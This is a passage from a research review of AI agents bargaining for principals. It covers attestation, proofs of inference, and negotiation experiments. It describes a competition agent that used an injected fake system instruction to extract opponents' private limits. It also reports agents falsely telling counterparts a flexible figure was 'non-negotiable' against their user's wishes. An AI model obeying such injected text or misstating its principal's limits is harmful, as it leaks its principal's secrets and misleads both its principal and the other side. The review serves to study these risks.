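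The protocol also lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation, which may come from a human. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means an agent that seems to have the final say may be able to consult its principal, and the card doesn't show whether it can.

### Identifiers, certificates and audits

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes several ways to attach more reliable information to an agent. "Identity binding" links the agent to a person or company, an agent ID distinguishes one running copy from another, and a certificate records claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval.

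Identity binding gives the supplier someone to hold responsible, but it may not deter bluffing. If the retailer's agent invents a limit and the supplier accepts $16,000, the supplier may never find out that the retailer would have paid more.

Even a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and a firm can change the agent's prompt, tools and credentials. The most mature standard they reviewed verifies which software process is running, but not what that process will do next. Many firms lack even basic identifiers for their agents. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

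A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

A competent auditor could still be very useful in bargaining, because it could read the agent's whole configuration and confirm the $16,000 limit without revealing anything else. But the retailer could edit the prompt after the audit, so the supplier also needs a way to know that the configuration hasn't changed since.

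### Attestation by secure hardware

A firm can run its agent in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer designed to stop outsiders from tampering with the program inside. When the program loads, the system computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. In a process called attestation, the system then signs a statement containing the hash, and the other side compares that hash with the hash of the program it expects.

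In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to show one part of an agent while hiding the rest. They placed a public safety filter in the secure environment and loaded a private agent behind it. Anyone could then verify that a reply had passed through the filter, without seeing the agent's prompt. Verification caught every change they made to the filter, the signed statement or the reply.

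The secure version took 34% longer on average. Producing the signed statement took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

The same arrangement could block any offer above $16,000 and let the supplier check that limit without seeing anything else. A price limit should also be more reliable than the filters Jin and colleagues tested, one of which missed 46% of unsafe content. If the agent has to submit its offers in a fixed format, enforcing the limit only requires comparing two numbers, which takes no judgement.

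Attestation covers only what the system has measured. In this experiment the agent used GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the statement could show which service the program called but not which model answered. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that measures much more, including the model, its add-ons, the agent's code and the policy it must follow, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent can silently acquire new tools. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions, but in its simulation the check runs only once, when a request first arrives, so it would miss a prompt rewritten after that.

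Running the model itself in secure hardware need no longer slow it down much. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz measured a 4–8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Confidential.ai's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the loss on the newer B200 is 1–3% with a good setup and 30–40% with stock software.

The supplier still has to trust the chip maker or cloud company. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own document on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the protection covers. This gap is serious if the retailer keeps the machine in its own building, so the supplier has more reason to trust an attestation from a cloud company that neither side controls.

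### Proofs that a model produced an output

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The firm publishes a sealed fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It can then attach a proof to each reply showing that the model with those weights produced exactly those words from the given prompt. The other side can check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

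Until recently, such proofs took far too long to produce. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole reply at once. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which reviews reported costs, lists a similar speed for another system, about 0.02 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model. Solberg's proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but a few cents is trivial in a negotiation over thousands of dollars.

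The proofs have other limitations. Sable proves the output of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The simplified version's most likely next token matches the original's 86% of the time, so the firm would have to use the simplified version to bargain. About 20,000 Sable proofs would also leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, but it checks only one token per proof by default and doesn't check the model's random choices.

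Language models usually pick words partly at random, so a principal could run its agent several times and send only the reply it likes. In the small bargaining game from the first section, suppose a tough agent accepts a low offer 5% of the time. A low offer is then worth 25 cents to the proposer, so he makes the high offer, which is worth $1. But once a low offer has arrived, the responder would rather have $1 than nothing, so she has a reason to run the agent again, and she could attach a valid proof to whichever reply she sends. Five tries raise the chance of an acceptance to 23% and the value of a low offer to $1.13, so the proposer will offer low if he expects her to rerun the agent. Sable prevents this by tying the model's random choices to a number that the other side supplies.

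Some systems save work by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that takes 12 milliseconds to check and reveals values only along a path through the network. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, checks random samples of the computation and keeps both the weights and the hidden prompts secret. By default, Song's system tolerates replacement of just under half the tokens in every reply. This may be good enough for a customer who wants to know whether a provider has switched to a cheaper model, because such a switch would affect the whole reply. In a negotiation, though, a single number can decide the deal. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the tokens would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and one altered figure in a 50-token message would still fall within it. Song explicitly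 states that the system does not protect against such small changes.

If the prompt is hidden, the proof shows that the firm is still using the prompt it fixed earlier but doesn't reveal the prompt's contents. The supplier would learn that the agent's instructions are the same as in the last ten deals, and would have to judge from those deals how tough the instructions are.

### Test conversations

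The supplier could also make trial offers, which at least show how the agent behaves. In the bargaining game, a low offer becomes worth making once the agent is soft in one conversation out of five. At that rate, an agent would look tough in all of 20 trial conversations only about 1% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a trial as in a real negotiation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test reliably detects a swapped model if the provider is determined to hide it. The provider can serve the right model whenever a question looks like a test, or mix in the substitute at random. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest variation is also a problem, because providers run the same model with different settings and default prompts, usually without documenting them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted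 LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify hosted models from summaries of their reasoning, but a retailer bargaining with a supplier has little reason to provide them.

A retailer can probably recognise a test even more easily than an AI provider can, because a test conversation never ends in a purchase. The supplier would learn more from a record of completed deals, if it could confirm that the same agent had made them.

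### From configuration to preferences

Suppose all these checks succeed, and the supplier knows exactly which model is running and what its instructions say. In the economic models, anyone who reads an agent's contract also knows its preferences. A prompt is much harder to interpret. Told to "negotiate firmly but protect the relationship", one model might hold at $16,000 while another raises its offer after the second complaint. (How much instructions change actual deals is the subject of the next section.)

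Reading an agent's weights would not settle how it is configured, because they are hundreds of billions of numbers with no readable statement of a goal among them. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer. It also describes a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then suggested that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. Even someone who knew exactly what the extra training contained probably would not have predicted that.

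If the retailer uses an open-weight model and reveals its prompt, the supplier can run its own copy of the agent and make it thousands of trial offers. The retailer can't interfere with these tests, so they should predict the agent's behavior much better than reading the prompt would.

A limit in ordinary software mostly avoids the problem. If the payment system can't release more than $16,000, the supplier doesn't need to know the agent's preferences. A principal that wants to commit to a price is therefore likely to do better with a simple rule outside the model than with a prompt, however carefully worded.

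### What stops the principal from going around the agent?

Even if the other side knows exactly how the agent is configured, it still doesn't know what the principal will do. In the bargaining game, a responder whose verified agent has refused a low offer can start a second agent with a softer prompt, or phone the proposer and accept. Replacing an AI agent may take only a minute, whereas Schelling's house buyer couldn't consult his board for months.

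A commitment to reject low offers is especially hard to enforce, because once the proposer has made a low offer, both sides gain if the responder accepts it. The proposer therefore has no reason to object if an unverified agent accepts. A promise to cooperate is easier to enforce because the other side loses if the principal breaks it, and so has a reason to insist on verification.

A principal can bind itself with money instead. Ao and Wu mention bonds and escrow among the familiar ways to commit. The buyer in the bargaining section who valued a machine at $100 could deposit $24 with an escrow company and agree to forfeit it if the price exceeds $76. This works like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, and the seller needs to know nothing about the buyer's agent. The deposit could also be held by a smart contract, a program that moves money according to fixed rules. That would answer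 Schelling's worry that the seller might persuade the third party to release the buyer.

But the escrow company or program has to be able to check the real price. The buyer could pay $76 for the machine and another $10 for "installation", and a seller who expects this will hold out for $86. Giving the agent sole control of an account until the talks end has a similar weakness, because the buyer may have money elsewhere.

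Principals may also try to disown deals their agents have made. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could at least provide evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular principal. A supplier should therefore find out whether an agent's promise binds the retailer before giving something up in return for it.

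### Are developers' limits a stronger commitment?

AI developers publish some limits that their customers can't remove. Ao and Wu compare the policies of four companies:

| Developer | What customers can't change | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Platform-level rules in the Model Spec | Lower-level behaviour |
| Anthropic | "Hard constraints" in Claude's constitution | Other behaviours that the constitution leaves adjustable |
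| Google | Blocks on certain core harms in the Gemini API | Filter strength for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content |
| xAI | Legal, safety and other guardrails | Most other uses, since the policy emphasises user control |

The limits a developer sets on an agent are a stronger commitment than the principal's own instructions because the principal can't rewrite them during the talks. Like the insurance company in Schelling's car accident example, the developer has a reputation to protect and is unlikely to change its rules to help one retailer close a deal.

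However, the limits in this comparison are meant to prevent harm. None of them sets a price or specifies how long an agent should hold out, so a supplier that knows them still has almost no idea what the retailer will pay. The retailer can also switch to another model, such as an open-weight one that it can retrain, and developers can revise their rules. To rely on a published limit, the supplier needs proof that the retailer is using that developer's model.

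Published limits can also fail, but they may still work as commitments. In Ao and Wu's model, an AI that must cooperate can become more attractive to its users if the restriction occasionally fails and lets them defect. As long as these failures are rare, other cooperative people still respond to the restriction by cooperating, and the user can sometimes take advantage of them.

Developers might help more by confirming what their customers' agents are running. A company that hosts a model could sign a receipt that identifies the model behind a reply and includes a hash of the prompt. Song dismisses signed receipts because the provider would be vouching for itself. That objection is much weaker in a negotiation, where the supplier distrusts the retailer and the provider normally has no stake in the price. Receipts would cost very little, but they wouldn't cover models that the retailer runs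 itself or stop it from opening a second account.

### The cost of being readable

An agent's configuration may reveal its principal's reservation price. In the machine example, the agents split the difference between their limits. Suppose instead that the seller can read the buyer's limit and then make a final offer:

| Buyer's limit | Price if the agents split the difference | Price if the seller reads the limit and makes a final offer |
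|---|---|---|
| $100 (honest) | $80 | just under $100 |
| $76 (tough) | $68 | $76 |

With an honest limit, the buyer's gain falls from $20 to almost nothing. A tough limit protects the buyer better, but the seller still pushes the price up to $76. Likewise, a retailer that reveals a $16,000 cap should expect to pay about $16,000, even if the supplier would have settled for $14,000.

The full prompt may reveal even more. If it states that the machine is worth $100 to the buyer but the agent must not pay more than $76, the seller knows that the buyer could still gain by bypassing its agent and paying a higher price. Principals should therefore leave their true valuations out of any instructions they plan to reveal, or use an auditor or an attested filter to prove only the limit.

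Readable agents are also easier to manipulate. A seller with a copy of the buyer's agent can test thousands of arguments before the talks and use the one that gets the most money. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could craft an agent to get around their filter because its code is public, and an opponent could study the code in the same way. Chan and colleagues add that identifiers can help attackers find valuable targets, and that knowing which services an agent often uses can help them plant malicious instructions there.

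Visible limits on an agent's own aggression carry a similar risk. In the earlier game, an agent that has to help pays $1 to give its opponent $3, even if the opponent gives nothing back. In Ao and Wu's basic model, this advantage makes selfish people more common over time, until nobody wants the restricted AI. They find that users of the restricted AI can avoid this if they are free to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted, but only in some equilibria.

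## Do AI agents carry their principals' chosen toughness into the deals they make?

In the economic models, a tough contract produces a tough agent, and an opponent who has read the contract gives way. But a language model told to hold out may concede anyway, and the opposing model may ignore a setting it can see. Researchers have run more than 200,000 negotiations between AI agents, with mixed results. A numerical patience setting that both agents can read substantially changes how much money each side gets, while private instructions to bargain aggressively seem to have very little effect.

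### A patience setting that both sides can read

Liang and Xu had AI agents negotiate a supply contract. The seller makes goods for $30 a unit and the buyer resells them for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Each agent's prompt included instructions for calculating its profit and both sides' patience levels, measured on the scale from Rubinstein's model (higher means more patient).

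Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when one side had a patience of 0.9 and the other 0.4. The theoretical figures come from solving the same bargaining problem with game theory.

| | Theory | Same model on both sides | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | Top models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
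| **Buyer is the patient side** | 91.4% | 70.9% | about 67% | 80.6% |
| **Seller is the patient side** | 13.1% | 40.2% | about 26% | 46.1% |

In theory, making the buyer the patient side instead of the seller should raise the buyer's share by 78 percentage points, but it rose by only 31 to 41 points. The agents responded to the setting about half as much as predicted, or less, and where theory predicts a lopsided split, their deals were closer to even.

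Liang and Xu also compared the effect of patience with the effects of model strength, the level of demand and who made the first offer. Together, the four factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that. The calculation left out the company that made the model, which mattered a lot. When the same model played both sides, buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

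This experiment comes close to the economists' ideal of a visible contract. The researchers put both numbers in each agent's prompt, so neither number could be a bluff. But changing the buyer's patience changed both prompts at once, so the results can't show whether the buyer's agent held out longer, the seller's agent gave way sooner, or both.

### Is the most patient agent the best one to send?

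In Rubinstein's model, a principal should make its agent as patient as possible. Liang and Xu tested this by setting one agent's patience at 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 while the opponent's stayed at 0.9. They then calculated each deal's value to a principal whose own patience was 0.9 or 0.7. The table shows how many of the nine models got the most valuable deals for the principal, on average, at the most patient setting.

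| Principal's true patience | Seller models that did best at 0.9 | Buyer models that did best at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| **0.7** | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Following the theory worked well for sellers here but poorly for buyers. When the principal was patient, five of the nine buyer models did better if their prompts understated that patience. By Rubinstein's formula, lowering a buyer agent's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should cut its share from about half to about a quarter. Instead, GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more per deal at 0.7 than at 0.9, and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more. The joint profit available averaged about $1,560.

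Delay explains a little of this, because these agents took about three rounds on average to settle, while Rubinstein's settle at once. When both agents had a patience of 0.9, they took 3.39 rounds. Lowering the buyer's patience to 0.7 shortened the talks to 3.09 rounds, which is worth only about 3% to a principal whose true patience is 0.9.

Mistakes may matter more for the weakest models. As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini accepted a loss-making contract in about a third of the main experiment's negotiations, so a setting that improved its results may have worked by preventing mistakes. The gains are also somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. However, their statistical tests rule out the setting having no effect.

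They did not run the design game, in which both principals choose their agents' patience. A principal can't assume that the most patient setting is its best reply, as it could in theory, and would have to test its own model in its own role.

### Do agents keep to a minimum?

The prompts in this experiment also included a simple rule to refuse any contract that would lose money. The three strongest models never broke it in 720 negotiations, the middle group broke it in 0.6% of theirs, and the three weakest broke it in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason step by step before answering, accounted for nearly all of these failures.

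A numerical limit in a prompt can therefore be quite dependable, which is encouraging for a principal who wants to commit to a price. But refusing a loss is easier to justify than refusing a profit. The buyer in the machine example, who sets a limit of $76 for something worth $100, needs an agent that will turn down a profitable deal at $80. An agent that also knows the machine is worth $100 might decide that its principal would want it after all, a possibility these negotiations didn't test.

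### Telling an agent to drive a hard bargain

Most people would describe toughness in words. One participant in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, told an agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and the answers went into the prompt for that person's agent. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

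The other side saw an agent's messages but not its instructions. When Anthropic compared participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining with the rest, it found no statistically significant effect:

- Goods from aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, well within what chance would produce.
- Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After accounting for their asking prices, the difference was about $1 and could easily have been chance.
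- Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, if anything.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the four parallel runs, participants had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Participants hardly noticed, rating the fairness of their deals 4.05 out of 7 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku.

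Aggressive instructions may still have an effect. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own bargaining style, and those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. Judging by the reported p-value, aggressive instructions could have saved buyers about $3 an item, more than the advantage of the better model.

The agents weren't generally bad at following instructions. One participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent wrote that way throughout the negotiation, including mentions of gazing at sunsets. It is less clear whether such instructions affect the price as well as the wording.

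### What happens to ruthless agents?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. According to Liang and Xu, the 2026 journal version covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. As in Project Deal, agents saw each other's messages but not each other's prompts.

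GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for how much it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's position. Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less out of the agreements they reached, while dominant agents got more. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed.

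MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to win much. This is close to Rasmusen's idea of toughness as a trade-off between a bigger share and a higher risk of breakdown.

In the theory of commitment, an opponent of a tough agent accepts a bad deal because the alternative is no deal. These opponents often chose no deal. That doesn't refute the theory, because they couldn't know that the badly behaved agent was bound to its position and wouldn't back down. The organisers had also told every agent that it could walk away. GPT-4o-mini's decisions to quit may not have been careful, since the same model often accepted losses in the supply-chain experiment.

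Opponents with worse alternatives might have stayed. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful. A retailer that buys most of a small supplier's output could probably use a ruder agent than the supplier could without losing the deal.

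A tough agent also doesn't have to sound tough. The agent "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well both at reaching agreements and at claiming value. Schelling's house buyer could likewise have been friendly, because his bet committed him however he behaved.

The competition also included an agent, "Inject+Voss", that got other agents to reveal their private limits. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents. Such leaks are another reason for principals to leave their true valuations out of their prompts, even prompts they plan to keep private.

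### The people who write the instructions

Project Deal suggests that instructions matter little, but Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), found that they matter a lot. People wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and the researchers compared the resulting deals with those people negotiated themselves in the same setting. The agents' deals varied at least as much as the people's, even though the same software did all the negotiating.

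*Agentic Interactions* then matched each agent with different opponents to test whether its results depended on who had designed it. It found that the designer's identity mattered as much as, and often more than, the information or code that the agents shared.

Some of this variation comes from skill. The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's actual objectives. People's personal characteristics predict how much of this ability they have. The researchers also warn of a "specification hazard", a new kind of principal-agent problem that arises from how people write instructions.

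Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this one. The two may be compatible, because Anthropic looked only at aggressiveness, while full sets of instructions also differ in their target prices, opening offers, priorities and what they leave out. Any of these could affect the price even if the word "aggressive" doesn't.

An agent can therefore differ from its principal by accident as well as by design. In this experiment too, the other side presumably saw only the agents' messages. If it had read the instructions, it would have had to judge both what they would make the agent do and whether their author had intended that.

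### When does it pay to misdescribe oneself to one's own agent?

A principal may want to correct for such accidents by giving its agent false information. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when this is worthwhile. The principal describes its interests to the agent, and each possible description leads the agent to some action. The most the principal can gain by lying is the payoff from the best action that any description would produce, minus the payoff from the action that the honest description produces. Dube calls this difference the agent's "within-range regret", and if it is zero, the principal should tell the truth.

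A buyer values an item at $100 and bids for it in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the buyer's best bid is $50, which wins half the time and gains $50 when it wins, for an average gain of $25.

Suppose the company that supplies the bidding agent caps bids at 40% of the stated value to make bidding more cautious. A buyer who honestly states a value of $100 gets a bid of at most $40, which gains $24 on average. If the same buyer claims a value of $125, the cap rises to $50 and the average gain returns to $25. The rule therefore gives buyers a reason to exaggerate and doesn't make their bids more cautious.

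Dube proves that limits on agents generally face this problem. No limit can simultaneously move the agent away from the principal's best outcome, let the principal reach that outcome by giving a different description, and keep honesty the principal's best choice. For example, a fixed cap of $40 would give the buyer no reason to lie, because no claim about value would raise it, but it would also rule out the $50 bid.

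Dube also tested models from five providers under a similar cap. With every model, honest descriptions left money unclaimed that inflated ones recovered. This shows that current models would respond to exaggeration if such a cap were in place, but since Dube imposed the cap, we can't conclude that developers' existing safety training creates the same incentive.

The theorem is close to a restatement of its definitions, and Dube claims little novelty for that part. But it helps explain why the users Kolumbus and Nisan study should be honest with their learning agents when the winner pays its own bid, but not when it pays the second-highest. Dube finds the reverse for an agent that bids whatever value it receives. When the winner pays its own bid, the learning agent learns to bid less than the item is worth, but the literal agent has to be told a lower value. So the incentive to lie depends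 on the agent as well as the auction.

Dube's calculation differs from strategic delegation because it holds the other side's behaviour fixed. Schelling's buyer binds himself to influence the seller, whereas Dube's buyer exaggerates to correct an agent that would otherwise bid badly, which works just as well in secret. If an agent serves its principal perfectly and nobody else can see its instructions, the principal gains nothing by misdescribing its interests, much as in Katz's theorem.

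This makes visible instructions harder to interpret. Suppose a seller's prompt sets a minimum of $70 for a machine worth $60 to the seller. The seller may be trying to commit to a high price, or may be compensating for a model that tends to settle for $10 less than its stated minimum. A buyer who reads the prompt can't tell which, and should want to know how the agent behaves with that prompt.

A developer's restrictions on its model can also fail to bind the principal. Suppose a developer trains its model never to lie about a price limit. A buyer who would pay $100 can tell the agent that the buyer can afford at most $76, and the agent will repeat this in good faith. An opponent who knows that the model is honest can infer that the agent believes the $76 limit, but learns little about what the buyer would actually pay.

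### Toughness that nobody asked for

Agents sometimes bargain harder than their principals want. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compared agents that worked alone from a written description with agents that could consult a user, who was played by another model and had to approve the final deal. The other side couldn't see these consultations. Across 11,200 runs with eight models and seven games, having a user raised the payout by 13.7% on average. The gain was largest in simple contests over money, at 36% in a price negotiation and 26% in splitting $100. It was not significant in two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods.

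The gain seems to have come from the users' information. It disappeared when the user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user gave substantive guidance only at the start.

Agents with a user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.35% of runs compared with 2.92% for agents working alone. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

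These false commitments were only weakly correlated with payout (0.08, compared with 0.39 for the extremity of the opening offer). One would expect this if opponents give little weight to claims they can't check. That would also hurt principals whose limits are real, since an agent that truthfully reports a fixed limit sounds just like one that has made it up.

### Why do the results differ?

The patience setting probably worked better than the aggressive instructions partly because it was a number in a formula. An agent that knows its profit loses a tenth of its value each round can calculate whether to wait. An agent with instructions to bargain hard has to decide for itself what that means, and may express it in its tone. The asking prices in Project Deal fit this explanation. Aggressive sellers did get more money, but nearly all of the difference went with the higher figures they had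 given their agents. (Some of them may simply have had better things to sell.)

The settings also differed in size. At a patience of 0.4, a dollar loses 60% of its value each round, so Liang and Xu were comparing a fairly patient agent with an extremely impatient one. Few people who ask for a hard bargain have anything that extreme in mind.

Talk can still affect how agents divide the profit. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, the division changed for four of the nine models. The buyers' share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, while the division shifted towards sellers with two of Google's models. A principal who changes only an agent's style may therefore move the price with some models but not others.

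Models also have their own bargaining tendencies, which an instruction has to overcome. When Alibaba's strongest model played both sides, the buyer got 91% of the profit. When it sold to models from the other two companies, it kept only 27%. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, compared with about 35 for the largest change in patience. A firm could lose much of what it gains from a tough setting by choosing a model that bargains weakly as a seller.

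Researchers disagree about how language models typically bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), which compared language models with 216 people and purpose-built statistical agents, the language models traded conservatively. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals, many of which were rejected, and still earned the most. The models in *LLM Rationalis?*, by contrast, tended to open at extremes, and newer models bargained no better than older ones. Anthropic found a clear advantage for the stronger model, as did Liang and Xu when they paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller by holding out longer, which looks much like the patience a principal might have set by prompt.

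Another difference is that opponents' patience was visible to Liang and Xu's agents, while the aggressive instructions in Project Deal were private. By Katz's argument, private instructions should matter less because they can't make the other side retreat in advance. The results fit that argument, but the experiments also differ in their models, goods, rules and kinds of instruction, any of which could explain the results.

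### Separating obedience from visibility

None of these experiments compares results when the other side can see an agent's setting with results when it can't. Liang and Xu list undisclosed patience among the things they did not test. The study by Cosentino and colleagues comes closer because some of its agents knew the other side's preferences. Those agents didn't reliably get better deals, which is a warning for anyone who expects visible toughness to work, since a commitment is useless against an opponent who understands it but doesn't act on it.

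The supply-chain experiment would need only a small change to answer the question. Researchers could set the buyer's agent to a patience of 0.4 or 0.9 and, separately, tell the seller's agent that the buyer's patience is 0.4 or 0.9:

| | Seller's agent reads that the buyer's patience is 0.4 | Seller's agent reads that it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is set to 0.4** | an impatient buyer, correctly described | an impatient buyer who looks patient |
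| **Buyer's agent is set to 0.9** | a patient buyer who looks impatient | a patient buyer, correctly described |

The buyer's toughness setting would be working as a commitment if the buyer's share depended mainly on what the seller's agent had read about it, and the buyer would then have good reason to make it visible. But if the setting raised the share mainly by making the buyer's own agent hold out, a private prompt would work nearly as well.

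In a further condition, the buyer's agent could announce the number during the talks instead of the seller's prompt including it. If AI sellers believed announcements they couldn't check, principals could get the benefit of a commitment by lying, at least until the sellers' owners noticed.

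## Can visible agents commit their principals to cooperate?

Most of the agents discussed so far have helped their principals take money from the other side, and when both sides sent one, both principals often ended up poorer. In the quantity market, two owners with tough managers earned $288 each instead of $400. But a contract that a rival can read could also commit a firm to hold back as long as the rival does the same. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that if everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can in principle become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game the agents play. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

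### A contract that rewards restraint

Fershtman and colleagues illustrated their result with two firms competing in quantities, and the quantity market from the earlier sections shows how such contracts could work. The firms' combined profit is highest when each makes 15 units and earns $450. Without commitment, they would not keep to these quantities, because if B makes 15 units, A earns the most, $506, by making 22.5.

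Suppose the owners can base a manager's bonus on what the rival produces. Each manager's target is 15 units if the rival makes 15 or fewer, and it rises by two units for every unit the rival makes above 15. A manager earns the full bonus for meeting the target exactly, and a smaller one for making more or fewer units.

The managers choose their outputs at the same time, so neither can react to what the other makes. But each has read the other's contract and can predict the other's output. If A's owner hires a manager who will make 20 units, B's manager predicts this and makes 25.

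| A's manager makes | B's manager makes | A's profit | A's profit if B had stayed at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | $396 | $396 |
| 15 | 15 | $450 | $450 |
| 16 | 17 | $432 | $464 |
| 20 | 25 | $300 | $500 |

A's owner therefore wants a manager who makes 15 units, and the same kind of contract achieves this. If both owners use it, the only equilibrium is for each manager to make 15. A manager who expected the rival to make 16 would want to make 17, and the rival would then want to make 19, so no pair of outputs above 15 is an equilibrium.

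Like a tough contract, this one fails if the other side can't see it in time or if the owner can secretly revise it, which would gain the owner $56 here. It also needs a reliable measure of the rival's output and a manager who will punish overproduction even when that hurts the firm. For example, if A makes 20 units, B earns $375 by making 25 units to punish A, but would earn $400 by making 20. Buyers would again pay $70 instead of $60, and a competition authority would probably see the contracts as collusion.

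These contracts lead to a unique outcome, but the owners could settle on other contracts. If B's manager visibly acts as if a unit costs $28, no contract for A's manager can earn A more than $288. The old pair of tough contracts is therefore still an equilibrium. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines a similar market in which owners can renegotiate visible contracts before they become common knowledge. It finds that the owners can coordinate on any market outcome that earns each at least as much as ordinary delegation does. In this example, these outcomes include $450 each, but also $600 for A and $300 for B.

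### Programs that read each other

A computer program can read a rival's program and respond to it directly, whereas a manager's contract can respond to a rival's contract only through the manager's predictions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this ability to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Players who choose for themselves both defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each player instead submits a program, which can compare its own text with the other program's before it acts. He proposed a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects.

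| | B always cooperates | B always defects | B cooperates with exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
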